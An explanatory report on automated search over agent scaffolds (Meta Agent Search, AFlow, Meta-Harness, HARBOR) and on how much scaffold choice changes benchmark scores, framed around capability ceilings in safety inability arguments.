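# Automated search over agent designs as a test of how capable an AI model can be made

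## What is a scaffold, and why would a safety assessment look for the best one?

A large language model takes in text and returns text. To have it do a job on a computer, such as repairing a program, engineers surround it with ordinary software that gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes, sends back the results and determines when to stop. This software, including its prompts, tools, memory and workflow, is the scaffold. The model and the scaffold together make an agent. Many 2026 papers call the scaffold a "harness".

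In automated search over agent designs, an AI system called the meta-agent writes the scaffolds. It proposes a scaffold, runs a model with fixed weights (the executor) inside it on a set of tasks, looks at the scores and proposes another. Researchers have built such searches since 2024, mostly to get better agents. The searches also matter for safety assessment because a model's test score depends on its scaffold. A claim that the model cannot do something dangerous is weak if the testers used a poor scaffold, and a search might find a good one. For safety, the central question is whether the best design the search finds brings the model close to the most it could do.

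### One bug, three scaffolds

Suppose a program for converting dates crashes on 29 February and someone reports it. In the simplest set-up, the model gets the report and the source file that looks relevant, and must return corrected code in a single reply. It cannot open other files or run the program. If the cause is in a different file, the model fails and gets no feedback that would reveal the failure.

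A scaffold can also include a shell, the text interface through which programmers run commands. The model writes a command that lists the files, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model writes the next command. The model can reproduce the crash, edit the code, run the project's tests and see whether its edit broke something else. A scaffold with a retry loop also restores the original files and starts a new attempt if the tests still fail when the model finishes. The model's weights are the same in all three cases.

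Real scaffolds can be almost this simple. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, describes one called Mini-SWE-Agent that has about 100 lines of Python: a loop, a shell as the only tool, one prompt template, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, has 43 tools, a permission system and sub-agents that it can start as needed. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Barbaste and colleagues warn that developers reported these figures themselves, with different models and at different dates, but the results still suggest that a model can do well on this benchmark with little more than a loop and a shell.

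### What an inability argument has to show

Elicitation, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls "part science, part craft", is work done after training to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task down, giving it tools such as a command line, generating several answers and picking the best, building a scaffold around it, and having several copies criticise each other. AISI cites research estimating that such techniques improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

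An inability argument is a safety argument that a model cannot do a dangerous task even when people try hard to make it. The argument depends mostly on how hard they tried, which is why several developers commit in their safety policies to serious elicitation before they rule a capability out.

A test under a weak scaffold cannot show that a model lacks an ability. An evaluator might give a model fifty bug reports and no shell, see it repair none of them, and conclude that it cannot repair bugs. The score is correct for that set-up, but anyone with access to the model could spend an afternoon writing the hundred lines of code that give it a shell. One success under any scaffold proves that the model can do the task, while a failure proves only that it fails under that scaffold. To rule the ability out, the evaluator has to make a claim about scaffolds that nobody has tried yet.

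In practice, evaluators argue that the model scored so far below the danger level that no better scaffold would plausibly close the gap. This argument can be reasonable, but it requires an estimate of how much a better scaffold could raise the score.

### The ceiling

Some notation makes the gap precise. Let M be the model and H the scaffold, and write J(M, H) for the expected score of M under H:

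J(M, H) = E[ score of M under H on a task ]

The expectation runs over the tasks in the test and over the randomness in the model's answers. The ceiling of M is the supremum of this quantity over all scaffolds:

C(M) = sup over H of J(M, H)

The supremum is the smallest number that no scaffold's expected score exceeds. It replaces the word "maximum" because a single best scaffold may not exist; for every design there might be a slightly better one. If an evaluator tries scaffolds H₁ to Hₙ, then by definition

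max J(M, Hᵢ) ≤ C(M)

so every expected score, including the best of a thousand, is a lower bound on the ceiling. (A measured score can overshoot J by luck, since evaluators run a finite number of tasks, but that is a sampling problem and more runs reduce it.) An inability argument needs the opposite kind of bound. It needs C(M) to lie below the danger level, and lower bounds alone cannot establish that, however many of them one collects.

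The definition also has to limit what H may contain. A scaffold with a file of the correct answers would score 100% with any model, and one that passes each task to a much stronger model would get that model's score. The ceiling describes M only if H is limited to scaffolds that hold no answers, call no stronger model and stay within some budget of money and time. Evaluators have to choose that budget, and the ceiling depends on their choice.

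### One attempt or many

The ordinary success rate is pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves in a single attempt. Someone who wants to cause harm may be content with one success in many attempts, and then pass@k is the better measure: the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Take one task on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

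pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts looks incapable when scored on a single attempt (pass@1). But it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 100.

The formula applies to a single task, so for a whole test one has to apply it to each task and then average the results. If an agent always solves five tasks out of ten and never solves the other five, its pass@1 and pass@20 are both 50%, whereas putting the average p = 0.5 into the formula would give almost 100%. Repeated attempts make rare successes likely, but they don't help on a task where p is zero.

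It also matters whether anyone can tell which attempt succeeded. For the date bug, the project's tests show this, so a retry loop can use them to get one good result from many poor attempts. A scaffold with such a loop has a higher pass@1 partly because it uses more compute.

### How much the scaffold matters

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) is a controlled comparison that tried to isolate the effect of the scaffold. Starace ran five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant. Answering them takes web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and an automatic scorer checks the short final answers. Starace used the 53 validation questions of Level 1 and the 86 harder ones of Level 2, with three attempts at each, and registered his hypotheses in advance.

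ReAct, the simplest of the three scaffolds, is a loop in which the model reasons, takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one role writes a short plan, a second carries it out with tools, and a third accepts the answer or sends it back. In the plan-then-execute scaffold, the model writes a full plan without tools, then works through it with tools under a fresh prompt. The Level 2 scores below are the share of all attempts that gave the right answer.

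| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute | Best minus worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

No scaffold is best for every model. Plan-then-execute is the best design for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but the worst for Haiku. An evaluator who picked the best scaffold for one model and reused it for the others would have understated some models' scores by ten points or more.

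Starace's headline gap for Opus 4.7 is 28 points, from 56% to 84%, which is larger than any in the table. That analysis excludes attempts that ended in a software error on the provider's side. On the Claude models, those errors affected the two structured scaffolds but not ReAct, so counting them as wrong answers, as the table does, understates how well the structured scaffolds perform. Excluding them may overstate it, because many of the errors arose after the software had cut earlier steps out of a long conversation, and long conversations probably go with hard questions. The true gap for Opus is more likely between 14 and 28 points than at either end.

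Starace points out that the ReAct runs used different tools, with a full web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Only the two structured scaffolds had identical tools, and the gap between them at Level 2 is 20 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini in the other direction, and about 4 for Opus and GPT-5.5. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off throughout to save money, and scaffolds might matter less, or differently, with it on. The comparison comes from one researcher and one benchmark, but it shows that double-digit gaps occur with current models under controlled conditions. It is also evidence against the hope that scaffolds will matter less as models improve. Starace had predicted smaller gaps for the more capable models, but once he had dropped the faulty attempts, Opus was no less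 sensitive to the scaffold at Level 2 than the much weaker Haiku.

A much bigger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

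Those two figures come from different settings of the model's reasoning effort, but ARC Prize also published scores for both scaffolds at the same setting. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard scaffold and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter; at high effort, 54.8% and 99.9%; at low effort, 17.5% and 98.0%. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still reached 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard result. Extra compute does not explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved under both scaffolds.

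The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI had looked into this two months earlier, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored poorly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in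 high scores and recommends its own interface in the same post, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra also showed a gain, and a larger one.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a neutral interface for comparing models from different companies, and it is a sensible choice for that purpose. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on one scaffold with Sol's 7.8% on the other. The Provider Adapter score is the relevant one for an inability argument, because developers who pay for OpenAI's interface can switch on the same settings. An evaluator who had run only the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 98%.

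ARC Prize also ran Astra under a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. Astra used it to build maze solvers and game simulators. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human players had no such tools. Someone assessing misuse would probably count the results in full, because a misuser would also have a computer.

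### Where the gap is small

Not every comparison finds gaps like these. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared commercial scaffolds with its own general-purpose ones in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It measured the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat plain ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random redraws of the results), so neither scaffold was clearly better. For GPT-5, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. METR also gave Opus four times as many tokens under Claude Code to check whether the budget was limiting it, and the estimated time horizon barely changed.

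Two papers on narrower fields report similar results. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, although token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a circuit design test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 56% and 72% across five scaffolds after two hours of work, and between 80% and 86% after six, a difference of three tasks out of fifty. Scores for different models spanned 54 points after six hours.

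A scaffold can change one model's score a lot even when the type of scaffold matters little on average. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied benchmarks of bias, truthfulness and similar traits rather than capabilities, and found that the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Yet on one of those benchmarks, a single scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

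Most of this evidence fits the view that the choice of scaffold often matters little for the final score, as long as the scaffold gives the model a working loop, suitable tools and a memory of what it has done. On this view, a model can lose most of its score if the scaffold lacks one of those. An evaluator cannot tell from a low score alone whether that has happened. ARC Prize's Standard harness was the official scaffold of a well-known benchmark, yet its effect on Sol became clear only after OpenAI's staff read the model's attempts at the games.

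### Tuning by hand

People have done most of the work of finding such faults. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, describes an example. METR ran most models under a basic scaffold called Modular, in which the model issues one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment, so the team ran it under a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe. The model writes a plan, then three candidate commands that follow the plan and three written without regard to it. It scores all six twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold executes the command with the highest average.

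Kwa and colleagues spent about two to three engineer-weeks iteratively developing scaffolds for o1, and as long again on scaffolds for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every other model in the paper got the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. The researchers therefore call their results "a reasonable lower bound" and note that some models may be more capable than the tests showed.

Two or three engineer-weeks is a lot of work for each new model, and much of it may have to be repeated for the next one. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better under ReAct and GPT-5 under Triframe, and AISI says that current elicitation methods transfer poorly across models and tasks. Someone also has to read the transcripts to find odd faults, then guess which line of the prompt or control code to change. METR found GPT-5 under Codex ending its runs by offering further help to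 a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 under Claude Code used most of its limited number of queries in an automated script that did not print the results.

Most of that work is reading text, editing code and rerunning tests, which language models can now do. Scoring is automatic, so the loop can run without a person. Barbaste and colleagues describe one such system, Agentic Harness Engineering, which started from a scaffold with only a shell, much like Mini-SWE-Agent, and evolved it until it reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. In the system's own tests, the gains came from the tools, the control code and the long-term memory, while changes to the system prompt alone did not help.

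## How does a meta-agent search for better agent designs?

Agentic Harness Engineering is one of many systems in which a model improves a scaffold by trial and error. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) describe every such system as having a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function.

The search space is the set of scaffolds the method can express. PromptBreeder, an earlier system, rewrites only an agent's prompts, so it cannot find an agent that runs its own code before answering, because rewording a prompt cannot add a tool. The search algorithm determines which scaffold to try next. It has to balance refining the best design so far with trying something unlike it, since a search that only refines will probably end at a local optimum. The evaluation function scores each scaffold, usually by the executor's accuracy on the search set. Hu and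 colleagues note that it could also measure cost, speed or safety.

Any of these parts can keep the result below the ceiling. Let S be the search space, C_S(M) the supremum of J(M, H) over the scaffolds in S, and Ĥ the scaffold that the search returns. Then

J(M, Ĥ) ≤ C_S(M) ≤ C(M)

The right-hand gap depends only on what the method can express. The left-hand gap comes from the algorithm, which may never reach the best design in S, and from the evaluation function, which may rank designs wrongly because it runs them on few tasks. Adding designs to S cannot widen the right-hand gap, but it may widen the left-hand one because a larger S can make the best design harder to find.

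### Agents as programs

Hu and colleagues made the search space as large as they could by having the meta-agent write agents in Python. Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, so in theory the space contains every prompt, tool and workflow anyone could build, and the right-hand gap disappears. How close the search gets to the ceiling then depends on how well it explores an unlimited set of programs in a few dozen tries.

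Their method, Meta Agent Search, starts from a framework of under 100 lines, with functions for querying the executor and formatting prompts. The meta-agent only has to write one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. The loop runs as follows:

1. The researchers fill an archive with well-known hand-designed agents and their scores. One of these, chain-of-thought, simply tells the model to reason before answering. Another, self-refine, has the model criticise and correct its own answer.
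2. The meta-agent reads the whole archive and a short description of the domain. It replies with its reasoning, a name for a new agent and the agent's code.
3. The meta-agent reviews its own proposal. It compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it is too similar to an earlier one, and looks for bugs.
4. It reviews the code again, this time against a list of common mistakes that the researchers wrote.
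5. The framework runs the new agent on the search set. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets the error message and repairs it, up to five times.
6. The agent enters the archive with its score, and the next iteration begins.

The meta-agent is prompted to design agents that score high and are "interestingly new", and to "THINK OUTSIDE THE BOX". Weak designs stay in the archive because parts of them may be useful later.

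### The 2024 results

Hu and colleagues first tried the method on ARC, the ancestor of the ARC-AGI-3 games. An ARC puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. They used easy puzzles with grids of at most 5×5 and required agents to write the rule as code, which the framework could test on the examples. GPT-4 was the meta-agent, and they used GPT-3.5 as the executor to save money. The search ran for 25 iterations on 20 questions, with 60 more held out, and each agent attempted every question five times.

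The best discovered agent succeeded on 13.7% of held-out attempts (about 41 of 300), against 8.0% (about 24 of 300) for the best hand-designed agent. The 95% confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also ran every discovered agent on the held-out questions and picked the top ones by those scores, which biases the winner's score upward. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Some of the winning agent's parts came from designs that had not scored well. Iteration 3 produced a pattern that later agents often reused: write several answers, refine them and combine the best. Iterations 5, 11 and 12 added varied feedback, expert reviewers for traits such as simplicity, and simulated human comments. The winning agent uses all of this. It writes five candidate programs, drops any that solve none of the examples, collects one simulated human comment and three expert reviews on each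 survivor, revises each survivor three times and passes the best three to a final call. This takes up to 41 model calls per puzzle. The best hand-designed agent, self-consistency, combines five answers and needs only five or six calls. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra compute, and only a comparison at equal compute can show whether it does.

The winner's published code also has a flaw. Before each revision, it splits all the feedback into words and puts them in a Python set, with a comment saying that this avoids redundancy. A set drops duplicates and does not preserve order, so the revising model received a jumble of words instead of sentences. The meta-agent could not detect this because the loop gave it the agents' code and scores but not the text passed between model calls. The score also could not show which parts of a 41-call agent contributed to its performance.

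Hu and colleagues then ran a separate 30-iteration search on each of four question-answering benchmarks. DROP tests reading comprehension, MGSM tests school mathematics in several languages, MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Each search used 128 questions, with another 800 held out, except on GPQA, where they used 32 and held out 166. The table gives held-out scores for GPT-3.5, as F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) for DROP and accuracy for the rest.

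| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimisation only | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains are large on DROP and MGSM but only three or four points on MMLU and GPQA, where each score has a margin of error of about three points. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had the knowledge for DROP and MGSM but made mistakes that a good workflow can catch, whereas on MMLU and GPQA it often did not know the answer. If they are right, a scaffold can raise the score only slightly where the model lacks the knowledge, unless the scaffold can look things up.

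The last column shows a run that started with an empty archive. It did somewhat worse than the seeded run on three benchmarks but 14 points better on MGSM. Both runs searched the same space with the same models, so the seeded run's MGSM design scored at least 14 points below the best design in the space. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the hand-designed examples narrowed the range of ideas the meta-agent tried. Chance may have contributed, since two runs of such a search can differ a lot, but that would also be a reason not to treat the result of a single run as the best available design.

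The agents also worked outside the domain of their search. The three best MGSM agents were tested unchanged on other benchmarks. The strongest scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent, and 31.2% on a harder version, GSM-Hard, against 18.0%. One of the three scored 71.9 on DROP, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. On MMLU the best of the three was about a point ahead, within the margin of error, and on GPQA all three scored below the best hand-designed agent.

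Agents transferred between executors less consistently than Hu and colleagues' summary suggests. They moved the three best ARC agents to Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent that ranked first with GPT-3.5 scored slightly below plain self-refine on both Claude models. The one that ranked third became the best on all three new models, with 48.3% on Sonnet against 39.3% for self-refine. GPT-3.5 seems to need an elaborate feedback system, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. A search that uses a cheap executor to save money may pick the wrong scaffold for the model the evaluator cares about.

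A run cost about $500 on ARC and $300 on the other benchmarks, nearly all of it for the executor's answers during evaluation. Every task was a self-contained question that didn't require a long sequence of actions in an outside environment.

### Searching along a tree

In *AFLOW*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attributed Meta Agent Search's weaknesses to its algorithm. The meta-agent reads a single, growing list of past designs, which they think makes it lose track of which change caused which result. Their method, AFlow, replaces the list with a tree and makes the search space smaller.

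In AFlow, an agent is a workflow, a series of model calls that Python code connects with loops and conditions. Each call has a model, a temperature (a setting for randomness), an output format and a prompt. AFlow fixes the first three and searches over the prompts and the connecting code. It also supplies ready-made building blocks called operators. Ensemble has the executor choose one of several solutions. Review and Revise has the executor criticise and then rewrite an answer. Test runs a program against test cases and returns any errors for correction. Programmer writes and runs Python to work out an answer. Custom covers any other kind of call.

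AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The method grows a tree of options and mostly explores the promising branches. In AFlow, every node is a complete workflow, and the root is a blank template, a single model call with no prompt.

Zhang and colleagues first set aside a fifth of each benchmark for the search. They run the blank template on it five times and keep the problems whose scores vary most between runs. This selection makes the evaluation more sensitive, since problems that the executor always solves are little help in comparing workflows. But it also drops problems that the executor fails every time, so the search is hardly rewarded for finding a workflow that can solve them.

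Each round then has four steps. The first, selection, picks a workflow to improve from the three best so far and the blank template. With n candidates and scores sᵢ, the probability of picking candidate i is

P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

Here s_max is the highest score. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms, and α sets how much differences in score matter. The paper's main text gives λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4, but the algorithm listing in its appendix gives λ = 0.4 and α = 0.2.

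Suppose the three best workflows score 80, 78 and 75 points and the blank template scores 70. With the main text's values, the probabilities are about 55%, 27%, 12% and 6%. The search builds on the best workflow in just over half of rounds, but about one round in seventeen starts again from the blank template, which gives it a way out of a local optimum. If the same scores were written as fractions (0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.70), all four probabilities would be within half a percentage point of 25%, and the search would hardly favour good workflows.

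In the expansion step, the meta-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the chosen workflow, a record of every change already tried on it and whether each one helped, and logs of the executor's answers beside the correct ones. It then makes one modification. The evaluation step runs the new workflow five times on the search problems and averages the scores. The last step, backpropagation, stores the result with the parent workflow, so that the meta-agent will see it the next time that workflow is selected. The search stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if the top three workflows don't improve for five rounds.

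Zhang and colleagues show how a search on GSM8K got from a blank template to its best workflow. The meta-agent added an operator in each of rounds 2 and 3, then adjusted a prompt in each of rounds 8 and 10. Other branches failed. In round 5, the meta-agent added a reviewer that overwrote carefully computed answers without reasoning about them, and accuracy fell. In round 14, it had the model rephrase the problem first, and the rephrasing put too much weight on discounts.

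Zhang and colleagues tested the workflows on six benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini to run them. HotpotQA contains questions that require information from several documents, HumanEval and MBPP consist of short programming tasks, and MATH contains competition problems, of which they used the hardest level. The scores are averages over three runs on the held-out part of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | One plain call | Best hand-designed method | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
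| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |

AFlow averages 80.3, compared with 76.0 for self-consistency, the best single hand-designed method, and 67.2 for Meta Agent Search. The paper reports these differences as relative improvements of 5.7% and 19.5%, which correspond to 4.3 and 13.1 points.

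AFlow's gain over hand-designed methods is largest on MBPP. The winning workflow writes three programs, has the executor choose one, tests it and tries to repair it if it fails. This takes four model calls if the chosen program passes at once, no more than self-consistency. The hand-designed methods in the comparison prompt the model and choose among its answers without running any code, whereas AFlow's Test operator used the first test case of each MBPP problem. This suggests that part of the gain comes from giving the agent a test to run, much as a shell helps with the date bug.

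In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, Meta Agent Search did worse than a single plain model call on five of the six benchmarks. This is strange because its archive normally starts with chain-of-thought as one of the seed agents. Chain-of-thought averaged 74.7 in the same test, and the best agent in the archive cannot have a lower search score than a seed. Either Zhang and colleagues left out the usual seeds, or the winning agent did well on the search questions and badly on the others. In any case, a competitor's rerun is weak evidence of what a method can do.

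A newer small model has also made Meta Agent Search's GSM8K result outdated. The best transferred agent from that search brought GPT-3.5 to 69.5%, while GPT-4o-mini solved 92.7% with one plain call. Switching models improved accuracy more than the whole search did, and AFlow added less than a point to GPT-4o-mini's score.

Twenty rounds with five runs each make 100 passes over the search problems. For MATH, the search uses a fifth of the 617 problems, or about 123, so it needs at most around 12,300 workflow executions. The winning MATH workflow makes six to eight model calls per execution.

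AFlow's designs also depended on the executor. With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, the HumanEval workflow that the search found using GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7%, while the one it found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8%, below self-consistency at 91.6%.

### Reading the logs

Meta Agent Search gave its meta-agent the code and scores of earlier agents. AFlow added a history of changes and the executor's wrong answers, but only for the workflow it was revising. Neither let the meta-agent look through the full record of the search so far, partly because no model could read that much text at once. Hu and colleagues had already suggested detailed running logs for future work.

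In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the meta-agent is a coding agent with access to files, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Each scaffold the search has tried gets a directory with its source code, scores and execution traces, which record all prompts, tool calls, replies and changes of state. The meta-agent searches these directories with terminal commands and chooses which files to open. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per iteration and referred to more than 20 earlier scaffolds. A single evaluation could generate up to 10 million tokens of logs, whereas the earlier text-optimisation methods that Lee and colleagues compared used at most about 30,000 tokens of feedback per step.

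The loop around the meta-agent is simpler than AFlow's. The researchers first evaluate a few starting scaffolds and store the results. In each iteration, the meta-agent chooses what to inspect and writes a few new scaffolds, each a single Python file. The system checks that each one runs, evaluates it on the search set and stores the logs. The system has no formula for choosing a parent, so the meta-agent can make a small edit to the best scaffold or rewrite it from scratch. After a fixed number of iterations, the system returns the Pareto frontier, the scaffolds that no other scaffold beats on both accuracy and cost. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 iterations and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved greatly.

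They tested how much the logs matter by removing them from a search on text classification, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as executor. When the meta-agent had only code and scores, roughly what Meta Agent Search had supplied, the median scaffold reached 34.6% on the search set and the best reached 41.3%. Adding model-written summaries of the logs changed little, giving a median of 34.9% and a best of 38.7%. With the raw logs, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%, so the median scaffold with raw logs beat the best scaffold without them.

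A control experiment supports this. Lee and colleagues had the same meta-agent write scaffolds independently from the starting design, with no search, and the best reached 44.2%. With the same evaluation budget, the more structured search methods OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover reached 43.3% and 45.6%. On this task, structured search without the logs did little better than independent sampling.

Those scores are from the search set, and test scores were lower. The selected scaffold averaged 48.6% on the test questions of the three classification datasets, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed method. Most of the gain came from one dataset, in which the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions. The selected scaffold scored 45% there and ACE scored 29%. On another dataset, in which the model predicts the ingredients of a chemical reaction, the selected scaffold scored two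 points lower than ACE.

In a second domain, olympiad mathematics, the search produced a method for looking up similar solved problems. On 200 new problems, models scored an average of 4.7 points higher with this method than with no lookup. The average covers five models, four of which the search had never used. But standard keyword search came within 1.3 points of the new method.

The third domain, Terminal-Bench 2, has 89 difficult command-line tasks. Lee and colleagues started from two strong public scaffolds, the better of which, Terminus-KIRA, scored 74.7% with Opus 4.6. The search raised this to 76.4%, a difference of one or two tasks. It used the same 89 tasks for searching and for the final score, so these figures don't measure performance on unseen tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code for memorised answers by hand and with automatic text searches.

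With Opus 4.6, Claude Code scored 58.0% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, and a hand-built agent called ForgeCode scored 81.8%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code and suspect that the agent relies on unpublished components. If the score is accurate, human engineers had already built an agent that scored five points higher than the search's best design, and an evaluator who took that design's 76.4% as the model's ceiling would have underestimated the model even at the time of publication.

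The record of the search shows why traces might help. Early on, the meta-agent combined changes to the scaffold's structure with a rewritten prompt, and two candidates performed worse. It guessed that the prompt had caused both declines and tested the structural changes without it. It then tried a safer change that only added to the existing scaffold, and this produced the best design of the run. Hu and colleagues' meta-agent, which had only a score for each design, would have had much less information to work from.

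Other researchers have since adopted Meta-Harness. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) uses it as the optimiser to study what kind of gain a better scaffold brings. *HERO* (2026) reran it as a baseline on four programming and database benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the meta-agent, three candidates per iteration and 4 to 11 iterations. The setup keeps the starting scaffold if no candidate beats it.

The meta-agent is also an agent with a scaffold, so a natural next step is to let it improve itself. Other researchers have built coding agents that rewrite their own code.

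### Tuning the switches

*HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026), by two engineers at JP Morgan, searches for better agent designs without a language model as meta-agent. It starts from a large existing scaffold, a Python version of OpenAI's Codex, with optional features such as a cache for tool results, a memory that persists between sessions and a compressor for long conversations. It treats the scaffold as about 40 switches and numerical settings, which give more than 2⁴⁰ combinations, roughly a trillion. The search cannot write new code, so C_S(M) here is only the best score that features already in the scaffold can produce.

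The two had first tuned the scaffold by hand over four rounds, adding features from published research and testing on Terminal-Bench 2 with a small executor, GPT-5.4 nano. The scaffold solved 15 of the 89 tasks with every optional feature off, and 17 in the best round. Adding a step in which the model checks its own answer before submitting lowered this to 13, because the small model kept changing correct answers into wrong ones. Replacing that step with three other published techniques lowered it to 12. One of the three shortened long tool outputs before they reached the cache, so the agent later retrieved the shortened text when it needed exact lines. Two others had no effect, because the scaffold never read back the lessons it wrote down from failures and never called the module meant to predict the next tool.

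HARBOR replaces this with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning settings when each test is expensive. A statistical model fits the results so far and predicts, for every untested combination c, an expected pass rate μ(c) and an uncertainty σ(c). The algorithm then tests the combination that promises the most improvement for its cost. It can run cheap tests on 8, 22 or 44 tasks before paying for all 89, and it considers only combinations that satisfy

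μ(c) − Φ⁻¹(1 − η) · σ(c) ≥ R₀ − δ

where R₀ is the pass rate with all optional features off, δ a tolerated loss, η a tolerated risk and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With η at 5%, the factor Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.64, so a combination qualifies only if the model's pessimistic estimate stays close to the baseline. This would keep out features like the self-check once the model has seen a few bad results. The version that Sengupta and Wang ran uses a simpler statistical model than the one they describe in full.

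The search returned a scaffold with only the memory and the compressor turned on, which solved 17 of 89 tasks. It matched the best manual round while using fewer features, and Sengupta and Wang stress that it beat the last manual round by five tasks. A more informative comparison is with the scaffold that had every feature off, which solved 15. They estimate the noise in a single run at about three tasks either way, so the difference between 17 and 15 could be noise.

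The other runs also show how much scores vary by chance. Five combinations that HARBOR proposed solved 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18 tasks. In the runs that scored 15 and 19, the features that HARBOR had switched on never activated. Both were in effect runs of the plain scaffold, so a gain of four tasks can appear between two runs of the same design. In the returned design, the memory feature never retrieved anything, and only the compressor was working.

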